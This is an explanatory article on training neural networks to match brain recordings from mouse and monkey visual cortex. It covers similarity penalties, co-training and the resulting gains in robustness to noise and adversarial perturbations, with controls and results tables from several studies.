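# Training neural networks on brain data to make them more brain-like

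## What it means to train a network on brain data

An artificial neural network usually learns from examples of the task it will perform, such as labeled photographs or text with the next word hidden. Some researchers also train the network so that its internal activity resembles recordings of brain activity from animals or people looking at pictures or listening to speech. They hope this will make the network better at handling noisy or unfamiliar inputs and its judgments more like people's. Donoso (2026), in *Human brain data*, calls such systems brain-trained to distinguish them from brain-inspired ones, which use ideas from neuroscience but not its data.

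The case for training networks on brain data rests on inductive bias, which is everything about a learning system, from its architecture to its learning rule, that determines how it treats inputs unlike its training data. Two networks that label the same clear photographs equally well can disagree about a blurred one, because the clear photographs don't determine how to label it. Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) argued in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* that artificial networks have rather unspecific biases and often rely on patterns specific to their training data, while brains generalize across large changes in sensory input. If brain recordings reflect some of the brain's biases, a network trained on them might acquire those biases.

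The technique is a little older than that argument. In *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2015; journal version 2016) trained a student network to copy the distances between images in a teacher network, so that two images that produced similar activity in the teacher would also do so in the student. The student classified handwritten digits more accurately than an ordinary network of the same design. The teacher was also artificial, but they suggested that a biological brain could later take its place. Sinz and colleagues then proposed what became known as the neural co-training hypothesis, that a network that learns a task while learning to predict neural recordings will pick up useful biases from the recordings. Which study tested it first depends on how strictly one reads the hypothesis. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell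 (2026) give early credit to *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* by Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), who used recordings from mouse visual cortex. Two years after that study, in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) still thought the hypothesis was untested, presumably because Li and colleagues had matched similarities between images rather than training the network to predict neural activity.

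### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. An electrode in the tissue detects spikes directly and times them to within a millisecond, with little instrument noise. But even high-density probes record only several thousand neurons at once (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025), while a mouse brain has about 70 million. Spikes are simple to turn into training data. Safarani and colleagues counted how many each neuron fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after an image appeared, which gives one number per neuron per image.

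Two-photon imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of an electrode. Researchers load neurons with a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium flows into a firing cell, then scan a laser across the tissue and collect the light. Zanichelli and colleagues report recordings of about a million neurons in mouse cortex. The timing is less precise than with electrodes, because the calcium signal rises and fades more slowly than the spikes that cause it, and a microscope that covers many cells may take only a few frames a second. Electrodes and two-photon imaging both require direct access to the brain, so nearly all such data on vision come from animals.

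Researchers mostly record human brain activity from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons have been active. It covers the whole brain and locates activity to within a few millimetres, but blood flow responds over seconds, and each voxel (the small cube the scanner measures) averages over tens of thousands of neurons, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages produced by currents in the brain. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses superconducting sensors in a helmet to measure the tiny magnetic fields those currents produce. Both follow activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly, since many different arrangements of active tissue would give the same readings. MEG locates activity somewhat better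 because the tissue between neuron and sensor distorts magnetic fields less than voltages.

With all of these methods, repeated measurements differ even when the stimulus is the same. A neuron's response to a picture varies from one showing to the next, partly because the animal moves its eyes, runs or loses interest, and the instruments add errors. Researchers can show each stimulus many times and average the responses, or give unreliable neurons less weight. They can also fit a predictive neuron model, a network that predicts how the recorded neurons would respond to a stimulus, and train on its steady predictions instead of the raw data. Researchers also use repeated showings to estimate the noise ceiling, the largest share of a recording's variation that any model could explain. If half of a voxel's variation is noise, a model that explains 40 percent of the total variation has explained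 80 percent of the explainable part.

### Comparing a network with a brain

A stimulus produces one pattern of activity in a layer of a network and another in a brain area. Each pattern is a representation of the stimulus and can be written as a list of numbers, one per unit or neuron. But the two lists can't be compared entry by entry. A layer may have 20,000 units and a recording 300 neurons, and no unit has a known counterpart among the neurons.

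A linear readout gets round this by predicting each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the network's units. The researcher fits the weights on some stimuli and tests the predictions on others. If the predictions are accurate, the layer contains the information that the neurons carry, in an easily accessible form. The method needs a weight for every pair of unit and neuron, six million in the example above, and McClure and Kriegeskorte preferred to avoid so many free parameters.

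Their alternative was to compare relations between stimuli. Researchers measure how similar the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, separately in the network and the brain, and enter the results in a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus. The pattern for a picture of a wolf may be similar to the pattern for a dog and very different from the one for a teapot. The network's table and the brain's are the same size regardless of how many units or neurons produced the patterns, so researchers can compare them entry by entry. Neuroscientists have compared brain areas, individuals and species in this way since the 2000s.

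A common score for the comparison is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X hold the network's activity, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let Y hold the brain's activity for the same stimuli. After subtracting each column's mean, the similarity tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of stimuli. In its simplest, linear form,

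CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0, for no shared structure, to 1, for tables that are identical up to an overall scale.

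Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score with this sensitivity. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same value for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli. Similarly, a linear readout with more units than images can usually fit any set of responses perfectly, so only its predictions for left-out images count.

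Scores of either kind measure brain alignment, meaning how well a model's representations match or predict neural recordings. This is different from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value. A chatbot could serve its users faithfully even if its internal activity were quite unlike a brain's, and a network that predicted every neuron in a monkey's visual cortex would have high brain alignment without needing any goals. Some researchers hope that progress on brain alignment will help with AI alignment. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, suggests that it might lead toward a solution. Mineault and colleagues, who favour more work combining neuroscience and AI safety, wrote that they had not yet seen brain data used to fine-tune a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

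### Adding a brain term to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Brain data enter as a second term:

total loss = task loss + α × brain loss

The weight α sets how much the brain data influence training. At zero, training is ordinary, and as α grows the network fits the recordings better but the task somewhat less well. Jain and colleagues use several brain terms, each with its own weight, for primary visual cortex (V1, an early stage of vision), the intermediate area V4, and inferior temporal cortex (IT, a late stage that supports object recognition). The weight can also change during training. McClure and Kriegeskorte lowered theirs steadily toward zero, so that the teacher guided the early steps and the labels dominated by the end. The labelled images and the images used in the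 brain recordings can come from different collections, since each training step can draw a batch from both.

One form of brain loss is a similarity penalty. It measures how similar the representations of two recorded images are in the network and in the brain, then averages the squared difference over pairs of images. Neural regularization, which penalizes a network when its representations depart from recorded ones, usually takes this form. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images (5,000 images make about 12.5 million pairs), so each training step uses a sample of pairs.

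In co-training, the network's early layers feed two branches. One names the object in the picture, and the other predicts the response of each recorded neuron, usually through a linear readout. Errors from both branches are used to adjust the shared layers. Safarani and colleagues trained a network this way, with the balance between the two errors also learned during training.

In brain-tuning, researchers start with a language or speech model already trained on large amounts of text or audio and train it further to predict brain recordings. They may omit the task loss entirely at this stage, so the model may or may not keep its old skills.

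Li and colleagues chose a similarity penalty because they considered it a tighter constraint than a linear readout. For example, suppose a layer has two features, each averaging zero over the whole image set, and two images produce the values (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between these patterns is 0, so the images are unrelated in that layer. If training stretches the first feature tenfold, the values become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine rises to 0.98, making the images nearly identical. A readout that predicts neurons from these features can still make the same predictions by dividing its weight on the first feature by ten. The stretch would therefore change a similarity penalty but not the brain loss of a co-trained network.

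It is less clear whether the extra tightness is worth having. The network's next layer can undo the stretch just as a readout can, so two networks with very different similarity tables may compute the same function. Kornblith and colleagues grant this, but they point out that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is sensitive to the scale of features, so the stretch still affects what the network goes on to learn. A similarity table also depends on which neurons the experimenters recorded. If those are a skewed sample of the area, a strict penalty makes the network copy the skew.

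### Testing whether it helped

Researchers usually test how accurate the network remains when they degrade the test images with random noise or a standard set of corruptions, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Improving accuracy on clean images is rarely the aim, and a brain term can slightly reduce it. Safarani and colleagues divide the network's accuracy on each corruption by that of an ordinary network and average the ratios, so a score above 1 means an improvement. These scores need careful interpretation because 1.5 could reflect a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 4 to 6 percent.

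An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the network err. In an example from Mineault and colleagues, a standard image classifier confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua a microwave after a change too faint for a person to notice. To measure robustness to such attacks, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 test images and took the median, so a larger figure means a more robust network. The size of a change can be measured as the largest alteration to any single pixel (the L∞ norm) or the square root of the summed squares of all the alterations (the L2 norm). Other studies fix a maximum size and report the network's accuracy under attacks within that limit. A weak attack makes either measure overstate the network's robustness, because it misses small changes that would have worked.

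Distribution shift is the broader case in which test inputs differ systematically from the training data. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls a cow a camel because the cow is standing on sand. Few people would make that mistake, which suggests also measuring whether a network errs on the same images as people. Raw agreement is misleading here because two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time, and who make independent mistakes, will still both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of images. Error consistency therefore counts only the agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance.

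An improvement on any of these measures does not yet show that the brain data contributed to it, because almost any extra term in the loss constrains a network, and that alone can help. In a shuffled control, researchers repeat the training with the same recordings assigned to the wrong stimuli. The numbers keep their overall distribution but lose their connection to the images, so a gain that survives shuffling cannot come from what the neurons encoded. Jain and colleagues point to earlier studies of V1 in which random numbers with similar statistics worked about as well as the real data. Even if the real recordings work better than shuffled ones, this shows only that meaningful targets help, not that they must come from a brain. Li and colleagues therefore added a control that used similarities from another artificial network.

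The effort spent on training with brain data could instead go into adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks. Each training step alters images to fool the current network, then trains it on those images with their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and tends to protect best against the kind of change used in training, but it needs no animals or scanners. Mineault and colleagues object that most studies of brain data compare their networks only with undefended ones, when for safety they should be compared with networks already trained to resist attack.

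## Mouse visual cortex as a regularizer for image classifiers

Li and colleagues chose mice for the 2019 experiment, even though mice don't see especially well, because genetic tools let researchers record thousands of mouse neurons at once and because vision is still one of the animal's main senses. They used two-photon imaging to record about 8,000 units (roughly, neurons) at a time in V1. The mouse's head was fixed, but it could run on a treadmill while it was shown photographs for half a second each. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They were shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels and stripped of colour, since mice aren't sensitive to the colours that matter in human vision.

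### From recordings to a similarity matrix

Each scan used 5,100 photographs. The mouse saw 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times, and Li and colleagues used the repeats to work out how reliable each neuron was. They calculated how much a neuron's average response varied from photograph to photograph (a variance, σ²) and how much its responses to the same photograph varied between showings (η²). They then multiplied all of the neuron's responses by

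w = σ / η

A neuron with σ = 2 gets a weight of 2 if η is 1, but 0.5 if η is 4. So an erratic neuron has little influence on the result, however strongly it fires.

After this weighting, Li and colleagues subtracted the average response to all photographs and took the cosine of the angle between the activity patterns for each pair, which runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. For the 100 repeated photographs, where averaging could remove much of the noise, the matrix of cosines looked much the same across mice and days. It differed less between scans, which sampled different neurons, than between single showings of one photograph to the same neurons. So the matrix did not depend much on which neurons were recorded.

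However, a hundred photographs are too few to train on, and the other 5,000 had each produced only one noisy response per neuron. To check how much the noise mattered, Li and colleagues compared similarities from single showings of the repeated photographs with the averaged ones. The correlation was just 0.39.

They therefore fitted a small three-layer convolutional network to each scan to predict every neuron's response from the photograph, the position and size of the mouse's pupil, and its running speed. Including the mouse's behaviour makes it possible to separate the effects of running and eye movements from those of the photograph. Li and colleagues then recomputed the similarities from these predictions, giving less weight to neurons that the network predicted poorly. For the repeated photographs, the new similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with those from the averaged recordings.

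The training target was the 5,000 by 5,000 matrix for the photographs that each mouse had seen once, averaged over eight scans. Its entries are similarities between the outputs of small artificial networks that Li and colleagues had fitted to mouse neurons, rather than between the recorded responses themselves. This matters for judging how much of the later benefit came from the mice.

### The penalty and the layer it shapes

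The network to be regularized was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. Its task was to classify grayscale versions of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. At each training step it processed a batch of these pictures and then a batch of pairs of the photographs from the mouse experiment. For each pair the penalty was

similarity loss = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

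where S_network and S_neural are the two cosine similarities. Li and colleagues added this to the classification loss with a weight α of 20.

Suppose the neural similarity of two photographs is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2. The arctanh function turns these into about 0.693 and 0.203. Squaring their difference of 0.490 gives 0.24, and multiplying by the weight of 20 gives a penalty of 4.8. A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a classification loss of about 2.3, so a mismatch of this size can easily outweigh the classification loss early in training.

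The arctanh stretches the similarity scale near -1 and 1. If the neural similarity were 0.9 and the network's 0.5, the gap would still be 0.4, but the loss before weighting would be 0.85 instead of 0.24. The loss therefore penalizes a gap of a given size most when one of the two systems represents the pair as nearly identical or nearly opposite.

Li and colleagues also had to decide where in the network to apply the penalty. V1 is an early stage of vision, which suggests an early layer, but they saw no principled way to pick one in advance. They calculated the similarity at layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 and combined the five values:

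S_network = γ₁S₁ + γ₅S₅ + γ₉S₉ + γ₁₃S₁₃ + γ₁₇S₁₇

The weights γ each start at 0.2, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. They can't be negative, and they must add up to 1, which prevents training from removing the penalty by setting them all to zero.

Nearly all the weight ended up on a single layer, usually layer 5 but in some runs layer 1 or 9. Li and colleagues attribute this to competition between the weights, in which training keeps pushing a layer toward the neural target once it starts to resemble it. The selected layer was probably the easiest one to adjust, so its position is weak evidence about which part of a ResNet corresponds to V1. The mouse data therefore directly constrained one fairly early layer and left the later ones free to adapt to the classification task.

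The second batch of images roughly doubled the training time, to about four and a half hours on one graphics card.

### Results against noise and attacks

Li and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength to the test pictures. At the highest level, the network with the neural penalty still classified about 50 percent of them correctly, against about 20 percent for the same network without it and 10 percent for guessing. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. They found the same pattern with a deeper network, ResNet34, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on noisy pictures rose steadily as they increased α, which had almost no effect at 2.

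They also trained networks with two other similarity targets. One was a shuffled version of the neural matrix. The other came from the layer of VGG19, an older image classifier, that earlier research had found most similar to V1. Both made the network more resistant to noise, but neither helped as much as the neural similarities.

They used two main adversarial attacks. Projected gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's loss, keeping each pixel's change within a limit. The other attack starts from a picture of a different class and moves along the boundary between the network's two answers until it is as close as possible to the original picture. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

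| Training | Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | Overall change (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Penalty from VGG features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Penalty from shuffled neural similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Penalty from neural similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | not reported |

The neural penalty gives the best result of the four similarity experiments, but the gain is small in absolute terms. One step on the usual 256-level brightness scale is about 0.0039, so changing each pixel of a typical picture by less than one step still fooled the neurally regularized network. The adversarially trained network withstood changes more than eight times as large. The shuffled control also improved the L∞ figure by 0.0005, compared with 0.0009 for the neural penalty, so more than half of the gain came from having any similarity penalty, regardless of which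 photographs looked alike to a mouse.

Li and colleagues reply by citing earlier work in which a network trained against L∞ attacks did badly when the attacker measured changes differently, and they suggest combining the two methods. Their supplement reports further tests with seven attack methods and four measures of the size of the change to an image. The neural penalty helped for two of these measures, the largest change to any pixel and the sum of all the changes. The text and the figure caption differ on which of the other two showed a benefit.

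The comparison with raw data is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues computed the similarities directly from the recordings, without the predictive model, the network did not become as robust to noise. They did not test it against attacks. They attribute the weaker result to variability in the neural responses, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. But the predictive model is itself a convolutional network, biased toward some image features over others, and some of the benefit could have come from that bias. The shuffled matrix doesn't rule this out, because shuffling destroys the contributions of both the model and the neurons. A better control would fit the same kind of small network to some other target and use its similarities instead.

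Li and colleagues said they didn't know which aspects of the neural representation made the method work, and called this the most important question. They wrote that an answer might let people train networks on the underlying principle without large-scale recordings.

### Replacing the neurons with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) proposed such a principle in *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*. They refitted predictive models to six of the mouse scans and compared the resulting similarities with ones computed from the pixels alone. To compute the pixel similarities, they wrote each photograph as a list of its pixel values, subtracted the mean, and took the cosine between the lists for each pair. The two sets of similarities were highly correlated.

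Attias and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with the same loss but used pixel similarities as the target. The network became somewhat more resistant to Gaussian noise and to an attack that follows the boundary between classes, but not to changes designed to fool another network. It became more resistant to two other kinds of noise only at high noise levels.

When they looked at the two matrices side by side, they saw the same pattern in both, but with more contrast in the neural one. So they exaggerated the contrast in the pixel similarities with a threshold:

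- above 0.8, the target becomes 1
- below −0.8, it becomes −1
- anything in between becomes 0

(They actually stopped just short of 1 and −1, where the arctanh is infinite.) Two photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.85 should now produce almost the same pattern in the network, while a pair at 0.6 should produce unrelated patterns. Attias and colleagues say the network treats the first kind of pair like adversarial versions of each other, so it learns that small differences in pixels shouldn't change its representation.

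With this target and a weight of 10, the network was about as robust to Gaussian noise and the two attacks as those trained on mouse data. Attias and colleagues conclude that this kind of regularizer can work equally well without neural recordings.

The pixel method is also easier to use, because the photographs can come from the classification dataset itself and can be in colour. Attias and colleagues normally used 5,000 photographs, but even 100, which make 4,950 pairs, gave some benefit. As with the mouse data, the penalty acted mainly on the lower layers. Attias and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help with some common corruptions and protects less well against attacks than the best defences.

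Anyone with a set of photographs can apply the threshold, so the practical case for recording mouse V1 to get this benefit looks weak. But plain pixel similarities did not produce the benefit, and Attias and colleagues found the version that did by looking at the neural matrix. They suggest that V1 roughly preserves the similarities between images and amplifies them.

Some of that amplification may come from the predictive model, though. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that similarities from the model spread over a wider range than similarities from the recordings. Noise in the recordings would pull their similarities toward zero, so the model may have restored the true range or overshot it. The pixel experiments don't show which happened, because Attias and colleagues compared the pixels with the model's output.

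The evidence that the two regularizers are equivalent also has limits. Attias and colleagues used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the network but can't inspect its weights. Li and colleagues had used attacks that exploit the network's gradients, which are generally stronger. The boundary attack in the main comparison also ran for only 50 steps, whereas Attias and colleagues ran 10,000 to study the smallest perturbations in detail. A short run may stop well before it finds the smallest change that works, so equal scores after 50 steps don't guarantee equal robustness. Two targets can also produce similar robustness for different reasons. A more informative test would subtract the part of the neural similarities that pixels predict and train a network on the remainder. If that network were no more robust than one trained with a shuffled target, the mouse data would have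 added little beyond the pixels.

Attias and colleagues also tested five of the neurally regularized networks and found them more robust than ordinary ones, which is the nearest thing to an independent check of the 2019 result. A Stanford student project by Liu, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Through Pretraining on Neural Data*, found no gain from putting a frozen model of mouse visual cortex in front of a classifier. However, that model covered just 32 neurons and predicted them poorly, and the method was quite different, so the result is only weak evidence against the similarity penalty.

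### A preference for coarse structure

Pixels can stand in for mouse neurons, which may be partly because both mostly reflect the coarse layout of a picture. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Broad areas of light and shade have low frequencies, while fine texture and sharp edges have high ones. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the cosine between two images' pixel values depends mainly on whether their large light and dark areas are in the same places.

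Mouse V1 also emphasizes low spatial frequencies. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, a 2023 follow-up by much of the 2019 team, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues estimated that a typical V1 neuron in the mouse experiment responded best to a pattern with about 2.7 cycles of light and dark over the height of the photograph. They also found that a few components, with mostly coarse spatial structure, could approximate the neural similarity matrix well.

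To test whether the regularized network had inherited this preference, they made hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class, such as the broad shape of a truck with the fine detail of a cat. As the cutoff between the two rises, more of the image comes from the truck, and at some point the network becomes as likely to answer "truck" as "cat". An ordinary network reached this point at a cutoff of 0.528, as a fraction of the highest frequency that the pixels can represent. The mouse-regularized network reached it at 0.371, so it could recognize the truck from a narrower range of low frequencies.

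Consistent with this, the mouse-regularized network improved most on common corruptions dominated by high frequencies, such as random noise. The average change needed to fool it was 3.09/255, compared with 1.34/255 for the ordinary network. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2019. Attias and colleagues found a similar shift toward low frequencies in networks trained with their pixel target.

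If a preference for coarse structure makes networks more robust, there should be an easier way to produce it. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary ResNet18 and trained it on colour CIFAR-10. The blurred network was about as robust as a group of published networks that others had designed to resist attacks or corruptions. Li and colleagues left the mouse-regularized network out of this comparison because it worked only in grayscale, so they didn't show directly that blurring can replace the mouse data. Too much blurring made networks worse on corrupted images because it removed information they needed.

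This explanation may not extend beyond the mouse. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had become more robust after training on fMRI recordings from people. These networks also relied more on low frequencies, and those that relied on them most tended to be the most robust. To test whether this shift caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained ordinary networks on photographs in which they had scrambled everything outside a chosen frequency band. Training that favoured low frequencies produced a much larger shift than the brain data had, but made the networks only modestly more robust. Training that favoured a middle band made them less robust, even though reliance on that band had been more closely associated with robustness in the brain-trained networks.

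Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. That doesn't necessarily contradict the account of the mouse regularizer. Their scrambling encouraged networks to use coarse structure but left fine detail available at test time, whereas a blurring layer weakens the detail in every image, including any detail an attacker adds. They also used ImageNet photographs, and the 2023 study had found that frequency explained robustness less well for networks trained on ImageNet than for those trained on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10.

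## Predicting monkey V1 as a second training task

Mice have blurry vision, so the benefit of copying their V1 may come largely from learning to ignore fine detail. Macaque monkeys see much more sharply, and researchers have long used them as a model of human vision. Safarani and colleagues tested the co-training hypothesis with recordings from two awake macaques. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot for a juice reward while grayscale photographs from ImageNet appeared for 120 milliseconds each. A 32-channel probe, lowered into V1 in each of 32 sessions, recorded spikes from 458 neurons in total. Safarani and colleagues used 24,000 photographs for training and another 75 for testing, and they showed each test photograph 40 to 50 times per session.

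### Two tasks on shared layers

The network was a version of VGG-19, and its main task was to classify grayscale images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The two tasks shared the first five convolutional layers. Earlier research had found that the last of these, conv-3-1, predicts V1 best. A readout from conv-3-1 predicted each neuron's spike count, so training on this task changed only the readout and the five shared layers.

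For the main experiment, Safarani and colleagues fitted a predictive neuron model to the recordings and used its responses to all 100,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures as targets, instead of the recorded spike counts. Both tasks could then use the same images, and the targets no longer varied between showings of the same picture.

Training also sets the balance between the two tasks, using two adjustable numbers, σ_c and σ_n:

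total loss = L_class / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

Here L_class is the classification loss and L_neural is the mean squared error in predicting the neurons. Increasing a σ reduces the weight on its task's loss but raises its logarithm term. For given errors, the total is lowest when σ_c² = 2L_class and σ_n² = L_neural, which makes each of the first two terms one half. Substituting these values gives ½ log L_class + ½ log L_neural plus a constant. Halving either error therefore lowers the total by the same amount, whatever units the errors are in, and nobody has to choose a weight by hand.

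### An oracle and a shuffled control

Co-training acts on only five layers, so it can't be expected to make a network as robust as training every layer on corrupted images would. Safarani and colleagues built a network called the Oracle to find out how much robustness those five layers could provide. They trained it on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, using the same 14 kinds of corruption as in the later test. An extra penalty encouraged similar activity at conv-3-1 for differently corrupted versions of the same image. They then froze the first five layers and retrained the rest from scratch on clean images.

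They also tested whether co-training can pass on robustness at all. They trained a readout on the frozen Oracle to predict the V1 data, then collected the readout's outputs for clean images. A new network learned to classify clean images while predicting those outputs. It performed nearly as well as the Oracle on most corruptions, despite never having seen a corrupted image. A robust teacher's responses to clean images can therefore be enough to make a student more robust.

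The remaining networks learned only to classify pictures, to classify them and predict the monkey responses, or to classify them and predict the same responses shuffled across pictures. The table gives their accuracy on clean pictures and their robustness score, on which the ordinary network scores 1. It also includes a network that learned directly from the recorded spike counts.

| Second task | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
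|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 1.00 |
| Modelled V1 responses | 46.3% | 1.18 |
| Modelled V1 responses, shuffled | 44.7% | 0.98 |
| Recorded V1 responses | not reported | 1.09 |

Co-training on the monkey responses improved accuracy on 9 of the 14 corruptions but lowered it by three percentage points on clean pictures. The gains were mainly on random noise, blur and digital effects such as pixelation. Accuracy on weather effects such as fog and snow did not improve overall, and the worst score of all was on lowered contrast. Fog and lowered contrast alter a picture over broad areas, so the network may have mainly learned to suppress fine-grained disturbances.

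In the mouse experiment, the predictive model's own biases could have produced some of the benefit. Training on recorded monkey responses involved no such model and still produced half the gain seen with modelled responses, with a score of 1.09. Safarani and colleagues think the modelled responses worked better because they were less noisy, covered four times as many images, and were for the same images used in classification.

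They then trained 60 networks with different amounts of neural data, from one neural batch for every 15 classification batches to five neural batches for every classification batch. Networks that predicted real V1 responses better were also more robust, even after adjusting for clean accuracy. The slope of this relationship was about 200 times steeper than for networks trained on shuffled responses. However, the amount of neural data could affect both V1 prediction and robustness, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

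### What the co-trained layer responds to

To see what had changed inside the network, Safarani and colleagues developed a method of reconstructing images from the activity at conv-3-1. They took a noisy photograph x₀, computed the activity it produced, and searched for an image x that would produce nearly the same activity:

minimize ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² subject to ‖x‖ ≤ r

Without the limit r, which restricts the total contrast of the image, the noisy photograph itself would be a perfect solution. With a tight limit, the search has to put contrast where it affects the layer most. Near x₀, the fraction of each component of the photograph that survives is approximately

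λ / (λ + γ)

where λ measures how sensitive the layer is to that component, and γ increases as the limit tightens. If γ is 1, a component with λ = 9 keeps 90 percent of its contrast, while one with λ = 0.1 keeps only 9 percent.

Reconstructions from the ordinary network had a lot of background noise. Those from the monkey-trained network had less noise and stronger edges and outlines. The Oracle also suppressed noise, but it tended to preserve the whole picture instead of emphasizing outlines.

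A preference for low spatial frequencies may explain much of the mouse result, and it could also remove noise. To test this, Safarani and colleagues adjusted each noisy photograph to match the reconstruction's mix of frequencies. If the network had merely filtered out certain frequencies, the two images should have looked alike. But the adjusted photographs had noisier backgrounds and weaker edges than the reconstructions, so filtering could be only part of the explanation.

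The emphasis on outlines suggested a connection with attention, because some neuroscientists think V1 helps direct the eyes to conspicuous parts of a scene. Safarani and colleagues made reconstructions of 70 clean photographs and used DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, to mark the regions most likely to draw attention. The monkey-trained network's reconstructions had a larger share of their limited contrast in those regions than the ordinary network's or the Oracle's did. Safarani and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. If attention to such regions causes the monkey-trained network's robustness, the Oracle may be robust for a different reason.

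### Matching V1 to improve accuracy

Two years earlier, *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties* (Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2019) had used monkey V1 data for a different purpose, to make networks more accurate on clean images. The team computed the similarities between neural responses to 270 photographs, using published recordings of 392 neurons in three anaesthetized monkeys. Their main network was CORnet-Z, a small classifier with four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. For the first 10 of 100 passes through CIFAR-100, they penalized the network when the similarities in its V1 stage differed from those in the monkey data.

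Accuracy rose modestly but consistently over ten runs. It was highest when the penalty was a tenth the size of the classification loss, and much stronger penalties reduced it. Applying the V1 penalty to a later stage made the network worse than an ordinary one. Training the later stages on V4 and IT recordings did too, although Federer and colleagues may not have found the right settings for those. The V1 penalty also helped when they mislabeled between 10 and 50 percent of the training images. Slightly more of the network's mistakes were within the right broad category, such as calling a mouse a hamster (23.9 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the ordinary network).

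But shuffled recordings raised accuracy almost as much, and the share of sensible mistakes was again 23.9 percent. Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the V1 data raised that share to 23.7 percent, while those with a mean about ten times higher left it at 22.6 percent.

The way Federer and colleagues measured similarity may explain why the mean matters. They took cosines without first subtracting the average response. For two long lists of independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cosine is roughly

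μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This gives 0.42 with the V1 values of 0.495 and 0.582, and 0.99 with a mean of 5. So the first target pushes the network to represent different pictures in moderately different ways, while the second pushes it to represent them all almost identically. Shuffling the recordings also leaves most pairs of pictures about equally similar. If representing pictures more differently in an early layer helps classification, the network could benefit without learning which pictures look alike to a monkey. Federer and colleagues did find that the V1 penalty made the activity in that layer more varied, but the variety kept increasing at penalty strengths where accuracy had begun to fall.

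*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) replaced the similarity penalty with deep canonical correlation analysis, or deep CCA. The team, which included two members of Federer's team, thought the penalty was limiting the method. The penalty makes a whole layer resemble a small sample of neurons, which respond to only part of the visual field, and it can't give less weight to the noisy ones. In deep CCA, one small network processes the activity of CORnet-Z's V1 stage, another processes the recordings, and each reduces its input to ten numbers. Training adjusts both small networks and the V1 stage so that the two sets of numbers become more strongly correlated. The small networks can learn to ignore unreliable neurons and any features of the layer that have no counterpart in the recordings.

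With this method, CORnet-Z reached 52.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.4 percent without brain data and 49.5 percent with the earlier similarity penalty. ResNet-50, a much stronger network, improved only from 68.1 to 68.6 percent.

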